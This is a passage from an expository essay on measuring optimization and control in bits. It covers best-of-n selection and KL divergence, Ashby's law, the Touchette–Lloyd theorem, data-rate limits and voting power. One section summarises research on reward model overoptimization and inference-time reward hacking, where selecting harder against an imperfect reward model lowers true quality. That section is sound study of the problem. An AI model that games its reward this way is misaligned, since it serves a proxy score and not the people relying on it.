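| 80% | 1.6 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 bits |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.322 | 1.322 bits |

An actor who matches the target exactly does worse than one who always keeps the lamp on, because always keeping it on also removes the entropy. Matching the target is best only if the actor can't change the entropy, and Wentworth shows that we can always describe a problem so that the actor can't. For example, if the actor can choose whether to settle something by tossing a coin or rolling a die, we assume that both happen and include both results in the description, whichever one the actor uses.

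The decomposition gives a goal a concrete meaning, as a picture of the world that the actor is trying to bring about. But as mattmacdermott objected, it doesn't measure optimization in bits, because the bits are just units of utility. In the table, keeping the lamp on instead of tossing a coin saves 1 bit. If we double both utilities, the preferences stay the same, but the saving becomes 2 bits.

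### Picking the best of n answers

Developers use KL divergence to measure how far they have pushed a language model toward a goal. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

To find the divergence, replace each answer's score by the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score lower. This fraction, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such fractions has the probability density nrⁿ⁻¹, and its divergence from the even distribution is the average of ln(nrⁿ⁻¹), which works out as

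ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Natural logarithms give this figure in nats. One nat equals 1.443 bits. For n = 1,000, the figure is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. For n = 2, it is 0.28 bits, and once n is large, each doubling of n adds almost exactly 1 bit.

Optimization power gives a different figure from KL divergence for the same selection. If the goal is a high score and the baseline is an ordinary answer, the best of 1,000 answers averages 10.8 bits of optimization power. A single answer with no selection averages 1.44 bits, although its KL divergence is 0.

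*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the reward model prefers "yes". The best of 1,000 answers is almost certainly "yes", so the divergence is 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, which is often the case for long texts.

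The divergence can be far larger when measured in the other direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a limit of n − 1 − ln n nats for the divergence of the original answers from the selected ones. For n = 1,000, that is 1,431 bits. The limit is so large because many of the model's ordinary answers are almost never selected.

The 8.5 bits are an upper bound on how far selection moves the model from its usual behaviour, but they don't measure how good the chosen answer is. Selection can only find answers the model already writes. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, and the reward model always scores correct answers higher, the best of 1,000 is correct 63 percent of the time. If one in a million is correct, the best of 1,000 is correct 0.1 percent of the time, though the divergence can be 8.5 bits in both cases.

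More bits may also bring little improvement. Beirami and colleagues show that an answer selected from n answers scores higher than a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With nine answers, this limit is 90 percent, and the divergence is at most 1.9 bits. Going from nine answers to 1,000 can add up to 6.6 bits but raises the limit by less than 10 percentage points.

The reward model may also prefer bad answers. If it gave every answer an arbitrary score unrelated to quality, picking the best of 1,000 could still move the distribution by 8.5 bits, but the answers would be no better on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a more realistic case. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and selected answers with the imitations. As n grew, the true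 score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, a good fit was

true score = d(α − βd),

where the true score starts at zero and the constants α and β depend on the imitation. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

On this curve, the answers are best at d = α/2β and return to their original quality at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 19 answers (2 nats), it would return to its starting level at about 8,100 answers (8 nats), and the selection would have achieved nothing by the true standard despite the larger divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other possible patterns, including quality that falls from the start and quality that falls before it improves. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining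 several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

KL divergence is even less reliable for comparing different optimization methods. Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, whereas best-of-n only filters its answers. Reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n to produce a similar improvement. A model's behaviour can change a lot in ways unrelated to the goal, and a small change can make a large difference if it is well aimed. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods apply.

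## How much an actor must know in order to control

An actor's control can depend on what it knows as well as on what it can do, as the example of the lamp with a push button showed. Several theorems specify how much an actor must know to achieve a given result. The oldest uses only the number of responses available to the actor.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he compared the number of disturbances an actor faces with the number of responses it can make.

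Suppose an aerial on a roof should point north, but each night the wind leaves it pointing north, east, south or west. In the morning, a caretaker can use a motor to turn it clockwise. The table gives the final direction for each starting direction and each turn:

| Direction in the morning | No turn | Quarter turn | Half turn | Three-quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | East | South | West |
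| East | East | South | West | North |
| South | South | West | North | East |
| West | West | North | East | South |

Every row contains north, so a caretaker who can make all four turns can always correct the aerial. If the motor can make only a half turn, the caretaker can turn the aerial from south back to north but can only swap east and west, so at least two final directions remain possible.

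Ashby's law of requisite variety states that the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits,

log₂(outcomes) ≥ log₂(disturbances) − log₂(responses).

The law holds because no direction appears twice in the same column, so each response leads to any given outcome for at most one disturbance. With two responses, at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome, such as north, so four disturbances must lead to at least two outcomes.

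The law doesn't apply if a column repeats an outcome. For example, if releasing a catch let a spring pull the aerial back to north, that one response would be enough for all four disturbances.

An actor with enough responses can still fail. A caretaker in the basement who can make all four turns but can't see the aerial would leave it equally likely to point in any direction.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

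In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a theorem that covers both the spring and the caretaker's eyesight. It compares blind policies, which choose actions without regard to the state of the system, with sighted policies, which respond to that state. If X is the state before the action A, and Y is the state after it, then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

The left side is the entropy the actor removes from the system. B is the most entropy any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution, and I(X; A) is the information the action carries about the starting state.

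For the caretaker's motor, B is 0, because each turn only rearranges the four directions. Removing all 2 bits of uncertainty about the aerial's direction therefore takes 2 bits of information. A caretaker who can tell only whether the aerial lies along the north–south or the east–west line has 1 bit of information. The caretaker can narrow four directions to two by making a quarter turn whenever the aerial lies east–west, but can't narrow them further. With the spring, B is 2 bits, so the caretaker doesn't need to look.

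The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) takes only a few steps. Consider all the occasions on which the actor chooses a particular action, a. On those occasions, the actor does just what a blind actor would do if it always chose a and started from the states in which the sighted actor chooses a. It therefore can't remove more than B bits:

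H(X|A = a) − H(Y|A = a) ≤ B.

Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, on average, as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). It follows that

H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X; A).

Tossing a coin to choose between actions can't help a blind actor. Touchette and Lloyd showed that some single action always removes at least as much entropy as any random mixture of actions. Choosing at random can even do harm. If the lamp is already off nine times in ten, tossing a coin to decide whether to press the push button leaves the lamp on half the time.

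### When information goes to waste

The theorem sets an upper limit on control, and an actor can easily fall short of it. Suppose a lamp starts on half the time, and a machine presses its button whenever a light sensor reports that the lamp is on. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the lamp ends up off 90 percent of the time, with 0.469 bits of entropy. This machine reaches the limit, because it removes 0.531 bits of entropy, the same amount of information the sensor supplied.

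If the lamp instead starts on 80 percent of the time, the sensor supplies 0.358 bits, but the machine removes only 0.253 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The other 0.105 bits remain as a correlation between the button press and the lamp's final state. The lamp ends up off 97 percent of the time when the machine presses the button and 69 percent of the time when it doesn't, so knowing whether the machine pressed it helps predict the lamp's final state.

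An actor can also waste information by overreacting. Touchette and Lloyd studied a controller that measures how far a system is from its target and corrects by the measured amount. Suppose a room's temperature differs from its target by about 1 degree, the thermometer's errors are about as large, and both are normally distributed. The thermometer then supplies half a bit of information. If the controller corrects for the whole reading, it replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error and removes no entropy. If it corrects for half the reading, the typical deviation falls to 0.71 degrees, and the controller removes half a bit of entropy, as much as the thermometer supplied.

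### A guessing game

Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. If they don't, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees none of the computer's digits can do no better than always enter the same string, such as 11111. A player who sees the first few digits should copy them and fill in the rest with ones. The table shows how the entropy of the output falls as the player sees more digits:

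| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output | Reduction from the latest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 4.94 bits | – |
| 1 | 6% | 4.85 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 2 | 13% | 4.64 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 25% | 4.11 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 2.83 bits | 1.28 bits |
| 5 | 100% | 0 bits | 2.83 bits |

If the player sees four digits, for example, they match 16 of the 32 strings. The computer also outputs 00000 when it picks that string itself, so this output has probability 17/32. The other 15 possible outputs each have probability 1/32. The entropy is (17/32) log₂(32/17) + (15/32) × 5 = 2.83 bits.

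Each digit carries 1 bit of information, but seeing the first one removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy and seeing the last one removes almost three bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each further bit of information. In this game, B is 1 bit. A blind player removes that much if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, and the player always enters 11111. The theorem therefore allows a player who sees five digits to remove up to 6 bits, and the player removes 5.

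Information can also be useless. Suppose a player sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one. The action carries 5 bits about the computer's string, but the strings never match and the output keeps all 5 bits of entropy, so this player does slightly worse than one who sees none of the digits.

### Inferring what an actor knows

The theorem also lets us infer the minimum an actor must know from how much entropy it removes. If the actor removes more than the best blind policy could, its actions must carry at least as much information about the state as the difference between the two.

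This limit can be well below the true figure. An observer who watched only the output of the player with four digits would see the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. Subtracting B gives a minimum of 1.17 bits of information, but the player actually has 4.

A different test gives a better estimate. If the computer picks only among the 16 strings that end in 1, the same player always matches and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which shows that the player has at least 3 bits of information. An observer who also sees the player's entries can replace H(Y) with H(Y|A), the uncertainty that remains once the entry is known. In the original game, this raises the lower limit from 1.17 to 3.06 bits.

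The limit is exact in a harsher version of the game, where the computer answers a wrong guess with a random choice from the 31 strings other than 00000. No blind player can reduce entropy in this version, so B is 0. When the computer picks among the strings that end in 1, the player with four digits again removes 4 bits, but this time, by the theorem, the player must have all 4 bits.

### Which blind policy to compare with

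Touchette and Lloyd summarised their result as showing that each bit of information lets an actor remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without that information. Their summary is easy to misread, because the baseline B is the most entropy an actor could remove without information from any possible starting distribution, not just the one it faces.

In the harsher game, suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. A player who sees the pick always matches it, which reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player can match it only half the time, and the random output after a wrong guess raises the entropy to 3.48 bits. The sighted player's 1 bit of information therefore makes the final entropy 3.48 bits lower than the blind player's.

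B is the best blind result from any start, so it is 0 bits, which a blind player achieves when the computer always picks the same known string. The theorem then correctly allows the sighted player a reduction of 1 bit. If B were the best blind result from the sighted player's start, it would be −2.48 bits, and the theorem would wrongly limit the sighted player to a reduction of −1.48 bits.

To find out how much a sensor would improve on acting blind, someone thinking of buying one has to calculate the best result with and without it, starting from the situation they expect to face. The theorem doesn't give the size of this improvement.

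### Steering toward a goal

Entropy only measures how predictable the result is. A lamp that is always on and a lamp that is always off both have zero entropy, though a person may want only one of them. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they considered the ability to limit it necessary. Some goals call for an unpredictable result. A poker player who always raises with a given hand is easy to exploit, so a good player has to vary their actions.

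Replacing entropy with expected utility makes the theorem useless. Any policy's average gain in utility is a weighted average of the gains from particular combinations of state and action. A blind policy can achieve the largest of these gains if the system starts in the right state. The best blind policy, given its most favorable starting state, would therefore do at least as well as every sighted policy, and the inequality would hold no matter how much the actor knew.

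A generalization from August 2026 instead measures how far the results are from a goal distribution, which may differ from one starting state to another. For each starting state, it takes the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the distribution of results, then averages over the states. Call this average the actor's loss. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss is the average of −log₂(chance of success). The theorem states that

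lowest blind loss − actor's loss ≤ I(X; A) + correction.

The lowest blind loss uses the actual frequencies of the starting states, which B does not. The correction depends on how far the actor still is from its goal, and is zero if the actor always reaches that goal.

A comparison with a "blurred" copy shows why an actor with no loss needs no correction. The copy takes each action as often as the actor does, but regardless of the state. The actor's results match the goal exactly, so the copy's loss is the average divergence between the actor's results and the copy's. Results can't be easier to tell apart than the actions that produced them, so this loss is at most the average divergence between their actions, which is the actor's information, I(X; A). The copy is blind, so its loss, and therefore I(X; A), must be at least the lowest blind loss.

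Suppose it rains on half of all days. A person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and wants to go out suitably equipped. Someone who cannot tell whether it is raining can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. The chance of success is then one half in either weather, so the loss is 1 bit. Someone who succeeds 99 percent of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.0145 bits.

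The difference is 0.986 bits. But if the second person always goes out and sometimes chooses wrongly about the umbrella, their actions carry only 0.919 bits of information about the weather. The inequality therefore needs a correction of at least 0.066 bits to be true.

The original theorem gives no useful limit in this example. If the only outcomes are "out and suitably equipped" and "not", a person who always stays at home makes the outcome certain and so removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather. The successful person removes only 0.919 bits. Since a policy that ignores the weather removes more, the theorem doesn't show that the successful person knows anything about the weather.

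The two theorems can give very different bounds even for an actor that never fails. Suppose a machine has four equally common faults, each with its own remedy, and a technician always applies the right one. A blind technician does best by picking a remedy at random, which succeeds a quarter of the time and gives a loss of 2 bits. The newer theorem therefore shows that the successful technician's actions carry at least 2 bits about the fault, which is the true figure. The original theorem gives only 0.415 bits because its baseline includes a blind technician who always applies the remedy for the first fault when only the other three can occur. The machine then always stays broken, and because that outcome is certain, it counts as removing log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty.

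### A password that opens a million-bit channel

John Wentworth asked how much extra control an actor can gain from one more bit of observation. He imagined giving the actor a random goal and measuring how much information the outcome gives about that goal, on average. He conjectured that observing k more bits could increase control, measured this way, by at most k bits. With the push button, for instance, seeing whether the lamp is on raises the actor's control from 0 bits to 1.

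But the conjecture is false. Suppose an actor can send a million-bit message along with a guess at a random 50-bit password. The message comes out if the guess is right, and otherwise only zeros come out. An actor who doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so the channel carries about a billionth of a bit, while an actor who knows it can send the full million bits.

Knowing part of the password helps the actor little until it knows nearly all of it. Each further digit doubles the chance of guessing the rest. With 30 digits, the actor can send about 1 bit on average, and with 40, about 977. With 49 digits, it guesses right half the time and can send about 500,000 bits on average. The last digit adds another 500,000.

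This doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because the theorem is about how much uncertainty an actor removes, whereas Wentworth counted how many outcomes an actor can select. If an actor doesn't have the password, the output is almost certain to be all zeros, so there is hardly any uncertainty to remove, but the actor can't choose a different output. The password lets the actor choose, and which message they choose depends on their goal, not on anything they observed.

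The theorem still holds if the lock protects something uncertain. Suppose the message overwrites a memory that holds a million random bits. Someone who knows the password can set them all to zero, which removes a million bits of entropy after learning only 50 bits. But B is also a million bits here, because it includes the case where the password is always the same and a blind actor always enters it.

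### Knowing the rules as well as the state

One objection to the password case is that the password's 50 bits are only a small part of what the actor has to know. A thief with the password to a bank account also needs to know that the account exists, which bank holds it and how to make a transfer. The password gives the thief so much control only because other people built the bank and filled the account.

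How much the rules add to what an actor must know depends on how regular they are. In a world of 1,000 binary digits, a rule might compare two digits and, if they match, swap two others. Stating that rule takes four 10-bit addresses, or 40 bits, so controlling 100 digits through 100 unrelated rules would take 4,000 bits of knowledge. But if one rule swaps two blocks of 100 digits, stating it takes only four addresses and the block length, or about 47 bits. Longer blocks take hardly any more. Similarly, a chemist who knows which catalyst makes ammonia can use that fact in every factory, because the laws of chemistry are the same everywhere.

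Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much an actor's policy reveals about the rules of its environment. They assumed that the environment has n states and m actions, and that all possible rules for moving between states are initially equally likely. Someone who sees a policy with one fixed action for each state, and learns that it is the best policy for some goal, gains exactly n log₂ m bits about the rules. With 10 states and four actions, that is 20 bits. The figure is the same for every goal that values some states more than others.

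There are mⁿ such policies. Before anyone knows the rules, each policy is equally likely to be the best, because relabelling the actions in any state turns one possible set of rules into another that is just as likely. Identifying the best policy therefore gives n log₂ m bits.

Real environments are usually more regular than this. If the same action were best in all 10 states, identifying it among the four would give only 2 bits. The information may also have come from someone else. A machine can follow a table of best actions that an engineer worked out, observing only its current state.

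### Control that never ends

So far, each actor has responded to a disturbance only once. A person who balances a pole on one hand has to keep responding, because any small tilt grows until the pole falls. The person therefore needs some minimum amount of information at every step.

Suppose an error triples at each step unless someone corrects it, and the actor learns 1 bit about it per step. With that bit, the actor can halve the range in which the error might lie, but the range then triples, so it grows by a factor of 1.5 each step. After ten steps, it is about 58 times as wide. With 2 bits per step, the actor can divide the range by four before it triples, so it shrinks by a quarter each step.

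In general, if an error grows by a factor a at each step, R bits reduce the range by a factor of 2^R. To keep the range from growing without limit when new disturbances keep arriving, the actor needs

R > log₂ a

bits per step on average. Control engineers call this the data-rate theorem. For an error that triples, the minimum is 1.585 bits. An actor can meet it by receiving 1 bit at some steps and 2 bits at others, as long as the average is higher than 1.585. If a system has several independent errors that grow, the minimum is the sum of their separate minimums.

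The rate also determines how closely the actor can control the system. Suppose the error doubles at each step, and new disturbances widen its range by 1 centimetre each time. The range settles at 2 centimetres with 2 bits per step, and at 1.33 centimetres with 3 bits. It can't fall below 1 centimetre, however high the rate, because the actor can't correct a disturbance before it happens.

Touchette and Lloyd had used their own theorem to derive a similar minimum for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. If errors grow by a factor of 2^λ per step, a blind actor can at best limit the rise in entropy to λ bits. Holding the entropy steady therefore takes at least λ bits of information per step. They applied this to the logistic map, a simple equation that can behave chaotically, slightly adjusting one of its settings to hold it near a target. At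 the four targets in their later simulations, errors grew by an average factor of between 1.19 and 1.73 per step, so the minimum is between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per measurement.

### When messages get lost

The data-rate theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter showed in 2006, in *The Necessity and Sufficiency of Anytime Capacity for Stabilization of a Linear System over a Noisy Communication Link*, that comparing log₂ a with a noisy link's Shannon capacity can give the wrong answer about whether the system can be stabilized.

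Suppose an error doubles at each step, and then a random disturbance with a mean square of 1 is added to it. A sensor sends the actor a message about the error at each step, but the link loses 30 percent of messages at random. When a message arrives, the actor removes the error completely. If each message holds 1,000 bits, the Shannon capacity is 700 bits per step, and the data-rate theorem requires only a little more than 1.

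Yet the mean square of the error grows without bound. Doubling the error multiplies its square by four, and the error survives only when a message is lost, which happens 30 percent of the time. If m is the mean square at one step, the mean square at the next is

4 × 0.3 × m + 1 = 1.2m + 1.

The mean square error starts at zero and reaches about 26 after ten steps, 45,000 after 50 and 400 million after 100. Longer messages wouldn't help, because the actor already corrects the error perfectly whenever a message arrives. The mean square error would stay bounded only if the link lost less than 25 percent of messages. At 20 percent, it would settle at 5.

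Even with 30 percent losses, the error is small most of the time. Its mean square grows because the error keeps doubling during rare runs of lost messages. The average size of the error stays bounded, however, because 2 × 0.3 is less than 1. A 30 percent loss may therefore be acceptable if the harm from an error is proportional to its size, but not if an error twice as large does four times the harm.

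Shannon capacity misses this because it lets the receiver wait as long as necessary for a reliable message, which an actor correcting a growing error can't do. Sahai and Mitter therefore used anytime capacity, the highest rate at which a link can carry bits while the chance of still being wrong about any given bit falls by a required factor with each step of delay. To keep the mean square of the error bounded, the link must carry more than log₂ a bits per step, and the chance of being wrong must fall by a factor of at least a² per step. An error that doubles each step requires a factor of 4, but on a link that loses 30 percent of messages, the chance that nothing has got through falls by a factor of only 3.33 per step.

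## Judging the influence of people and groups

A rough estimate from an online discussion puts humanity's control over the world at no more than 400 gigabits (400 billion bits) per second. This is 8 billion people multiplied by an assumed maximum of 50 bits' worth of choices per person each second. At 10 bits per person, which is closer to most measurements, the total is 80 gigabits per second.

To judge the estimate, we need to know how fast a person can choose, whether we can add up the figures for different people, and what we could infer from a total about their influence.

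### How fast a person can choose

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. If the typist chose among 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit. Meister said in an interview with The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

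Their other examples include:

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Speaking | Information density × speed, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising an object | Measured over half a second | 30–50 |

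The estimate for humanity uses 50 bits, which is the top of the range for a task that lasts half a second. Zheng and Meister say many of their figures are rough, and probably right to within a factor of 2. At least one doesn't follow from its inputs. They give about 7 bits a second as an upper limit for Tetris, but choosing among 36 placements three or four times a second would take 16 to 21 bits a second.

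Some laboratory figures are lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) reports a limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental processes that select what to deal with first. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a mouse.

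The figure also depends on what counts as a different action. Zheng and Meister count actions as different only if the difference affects the task. Pressing another key changes the text, but holding a key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 doesn't, so they ignore the difference in timing. For speech, the choice between measuring sounds and measuring words matters a good deal. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words.

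Most of the published disagreement is about this choice. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that the paper had found a real upper limit, at roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, also a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates that describing just a person's basic posture would take about 465 bits per second. Angle wrote this for Paradromics, a brain-implant company that benefits if people believe they need a faster connection.

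These replies are consistent with the lower figure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the figure covers only information that changes the result of the task, and attributes much of the complexity of behaviour to the body, lower levels of control and the environment. When measuring influence, which movements to count depends on the outcome. Exact posture, for example, counts when a dancer performs for an audience but not when a typist writes for a reader.

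A more serious problem is that Zheng and Meister weren't measuring influence. Their formula is

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where A is what the person does in the next second and C is the context, including the task. This measures how closely the actions follow the context. A typist who copies without error scores 10 bits per second, although someone else chose every word. If the typist were writing a letter instead, the same 10 bits could be the typist's own.

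The figure also isn't a proven maximum, because a rate that someone has achieved only shows that their capacity is at least that high. World champions in very different activities all reach rates in the same range. This is good evidence for a ceiling in those activities, but people might achieve higher rates in others.

### Multiplying by eight billion

A group can't choose among more combinations than its members' separate choices allow, so the sum of everyone's limits is an upper limit on what they can select together. The estimate of 80 gigabits assumed that everyone's choices were independent and that humanity acted as a single rational agent. If those assumptions are wrong, the true figure is lower. Accounting for the third of people who are asleep at any time also lowers the estimate, to 53 gigabits.

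A reader of the estimate asked whether 400 gigabits per second was a small or a large amount of control, and nobody could say. It seems large if you count the alternatives, because 2 to the power of 400 billion has about 120 billion digits, which would fill 40 million pages at 3,000 digits a page. But 400 gigabits is also 50 gigabytes, so a record of everything humanity selected in one second would fit on a single Blu-ray disc.

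### One press of a button

The estimate came with a claim that an individual agent making one yes-or-no choice per second can at best halve the set of possible worlds each second, keeping the half it prefers, no matter how clever it is. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave a counterexample in which someone writes a program for a superintelligent AI whose goal is to do whatever the person who pressed "go" would want, and then presses "go". That one press starts a process that could act on the person's behalf without limit. The author accepted that the claim was not quite right.

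The mistake was to assume that each of the two choices leads to half of the possible worlds. Suppose that, if nobody pressed the button, the chance of a world as good as the one the program brings about would be 1 in 2^1,000. The result then scores 1,000 bits of optimization power, but pressing the button conveyed at most 1 bit, because it selected between only two futures. The rest came from the program and what it did afterward.

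The program may also respond to facts about the user that the button press didn't convey. If it would do something different for each of 8 billion possible users, the user's identity can determine up to 33 bits of the outcome, but the user didn't select those bits by pressing the button.

The upper limit on bits still measures how many alternatives someone chose among. If the program offered 1,024 plans and knew nothing about the user, the user would have to supply 10 bits to get a particular one, which a single press could not do. But the limit doesn't measure how large the consequences of the choice were, just as it didn't distinguish the switch for a porch light from the valve for a town's water supply.

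### What one vote carries

We can calculate exactly how much each person's vote contributes to the result of an election. Suppose three people vote yes or no, each by tossing a fair coin, and the majority wins. The result has 1 bit of entropy, and the three votes together determine it.

Someone who sees only Ana's vote can predict the result correctly three times in four, since Ana loses only if both others vote against her. Her vote alone therefore carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the result.

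Ana's vote is pivotal, meaning it decides the result, when the other two votes differ. This happens half the time. To someone who has already seen those two votes, hers carries 1 bit of information about the result when it is pivotal and 0 bits otherwise, so the average is 0.5 bits.

In a larger election with an even number m of other voters, the chance that they split equally is about √(2/πm). If m is a million, this is 0.0008, so a vote carries 0.0008 bits given the others. On its own it carries far less. If p is the chance of being pivotal, a voter is on the winning side with probability (1 + p)/2, and when p is small this gives about 0.72p² bits. The table compares the two elections, in bits:

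| | 3 voters | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| One vote alone | 0.189 | 0.0000005 |
| One vote, given all the others | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| Sum of the figures for votes alone | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Sum of the figures given the others | 1.5 | 798 |
| All votes together | 1 | 1 |

*Voting power* (Diskin and Koppel, 2010) bases an information-theoretic account of voting on the distinction between informativeness and control. A voter's informativeness is the uncertainty about the outcome that their vote alone removes, and their control is the uncertainty that remains after everyone else has voted. Informativeness is the right measure for a pollster who finds one ballot on the floor, while a citizen deciding whether it is worth voting should use control, since it gives the chance of making a difference.

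Neither figure is necessarily proportional to a person's share of the votes. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, and a motion needs more than half. Any two of them can pass it, so each has 0.5 bits of control and 0.189 bits of informativeness, just like the three equal voters. If one of the larger shareholders buys 2 percent of the votes from the other, the holdings become 51, 47 and 2. The shareholder with 51 percent now has 1 bit by both measures, and the others have none.

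### Voters who don't toss coins

The best-known index of voting power, named after John Banzhaf, is the chance that a voter decides the outcome if all combinations of votes are equally likely. This assumption matters a great deal in a large electorate. If each of the million other voters has a 51 percent chance of voting yes instead of 50 percent, the chance that they split equally drops from about 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 10^90.

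In practice nobody knows the lean so precisely. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 percent, the chance of an equal split is about 1 in 100,000. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the chance is 1 in 1,000,001. Another standard measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, uses this last assumption. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes both indices as measuring influence under different probabilities for the votes.

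Critics had long objected that real coalitions are not all equally likely. Diskin and Koppel's definitions use the actual probabilities of votes, even when some voters follow others, so researchers can apply them to voting records. In *The Measurement of Voting Power as a Special Case of the Measurement of Political Power*, Diskin and Koppel (2014) proposed a more general definition of political power, which extends Banzhaf's index when applied to voting.

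But when votes depend on one another, the two figures can fail to show who is responsible. Suppose Ana tosses a coin, Ben always copies her, and Cara tosses her own coin. Ana and Ben always win, so each has 1 bit of informativeness, while Cara has 0. All three have 0 bits of control, because in each case the other two votes are enough to predict the result. Yet Ana decides every election, since changing her vote before Ben copied it would change the result.

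The figures would be the same if Ana copied Ben or if both took instructions from a party leader. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what would happen if one person voted differently. We needed the same kind of information when Ana and Ben copied each other's lamps.

Records of real votes also show that people don't always use the power they have. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examined LiquidFeedback, a platform where members of Germany's Pirate Party could vote on proposals or hand their votes to other members. Some members collected enough votes to decide many results alone. The study counted how often such a member had enough weight to decide the result (potential power) and how often the member's vote actually reversed it (exercised power). On average, exercised power was about a third of potential power. Without the delegated votes, 84.9 percent of the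 results would have been the same.

The study also compared potential power with two theoretical indices, and neither matched it closely. This suggests that voting rules alone can be a poor guide to real influence, though the study covered only one party's platform and the indices may perform differently elsewhere.

### Why individual figures don't add up

In the election with 1,000,001 voters, the voters' control adds up to 798 bits, although the result contains only 1 bit. The total is too high because a close vote counts the same result in full for every pivotal voter. If two of three voters say yes and one says no, either of the two could have reversed the decision, so each gets credit for the whole bit. Adding up informativeness gives too low a total, because it leaves out what the votes reveal only in combination.

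The figures add up if we reveal the votes one at a time. With three voters, the first vote provides 0.189 bits, the second adds 0.311 and the third adds 0.5, for a total of 1. Each voter's share depends on the order, but averaged over every possible order, it is a third of a bit.

This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't measure how much difference anyone could make. Felsenthal and Machover, in *Voting Power: A Story of Misreinvention*, trace much confusion to researchers who treated influence like a fixed sum of money to be shared out. If one business partner takes more of the profit, the others must get less. But one person's gain in influence doesn't have to reduce anyone else's, because people can hinder or help each other.

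Suppose Ana and Ben run a company together. If they agree on a proposal, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a coin toss settles it. When each chooses independently, with yes and no equally likely, their choices together pass 0.5 bits to the decision, and the coin accounts for the other 0.5 bits. If they agree beforehand to vote the same way, they pass the full bit. If Ben always opposes Ana, the coin decides every time and they pass 0 bits.

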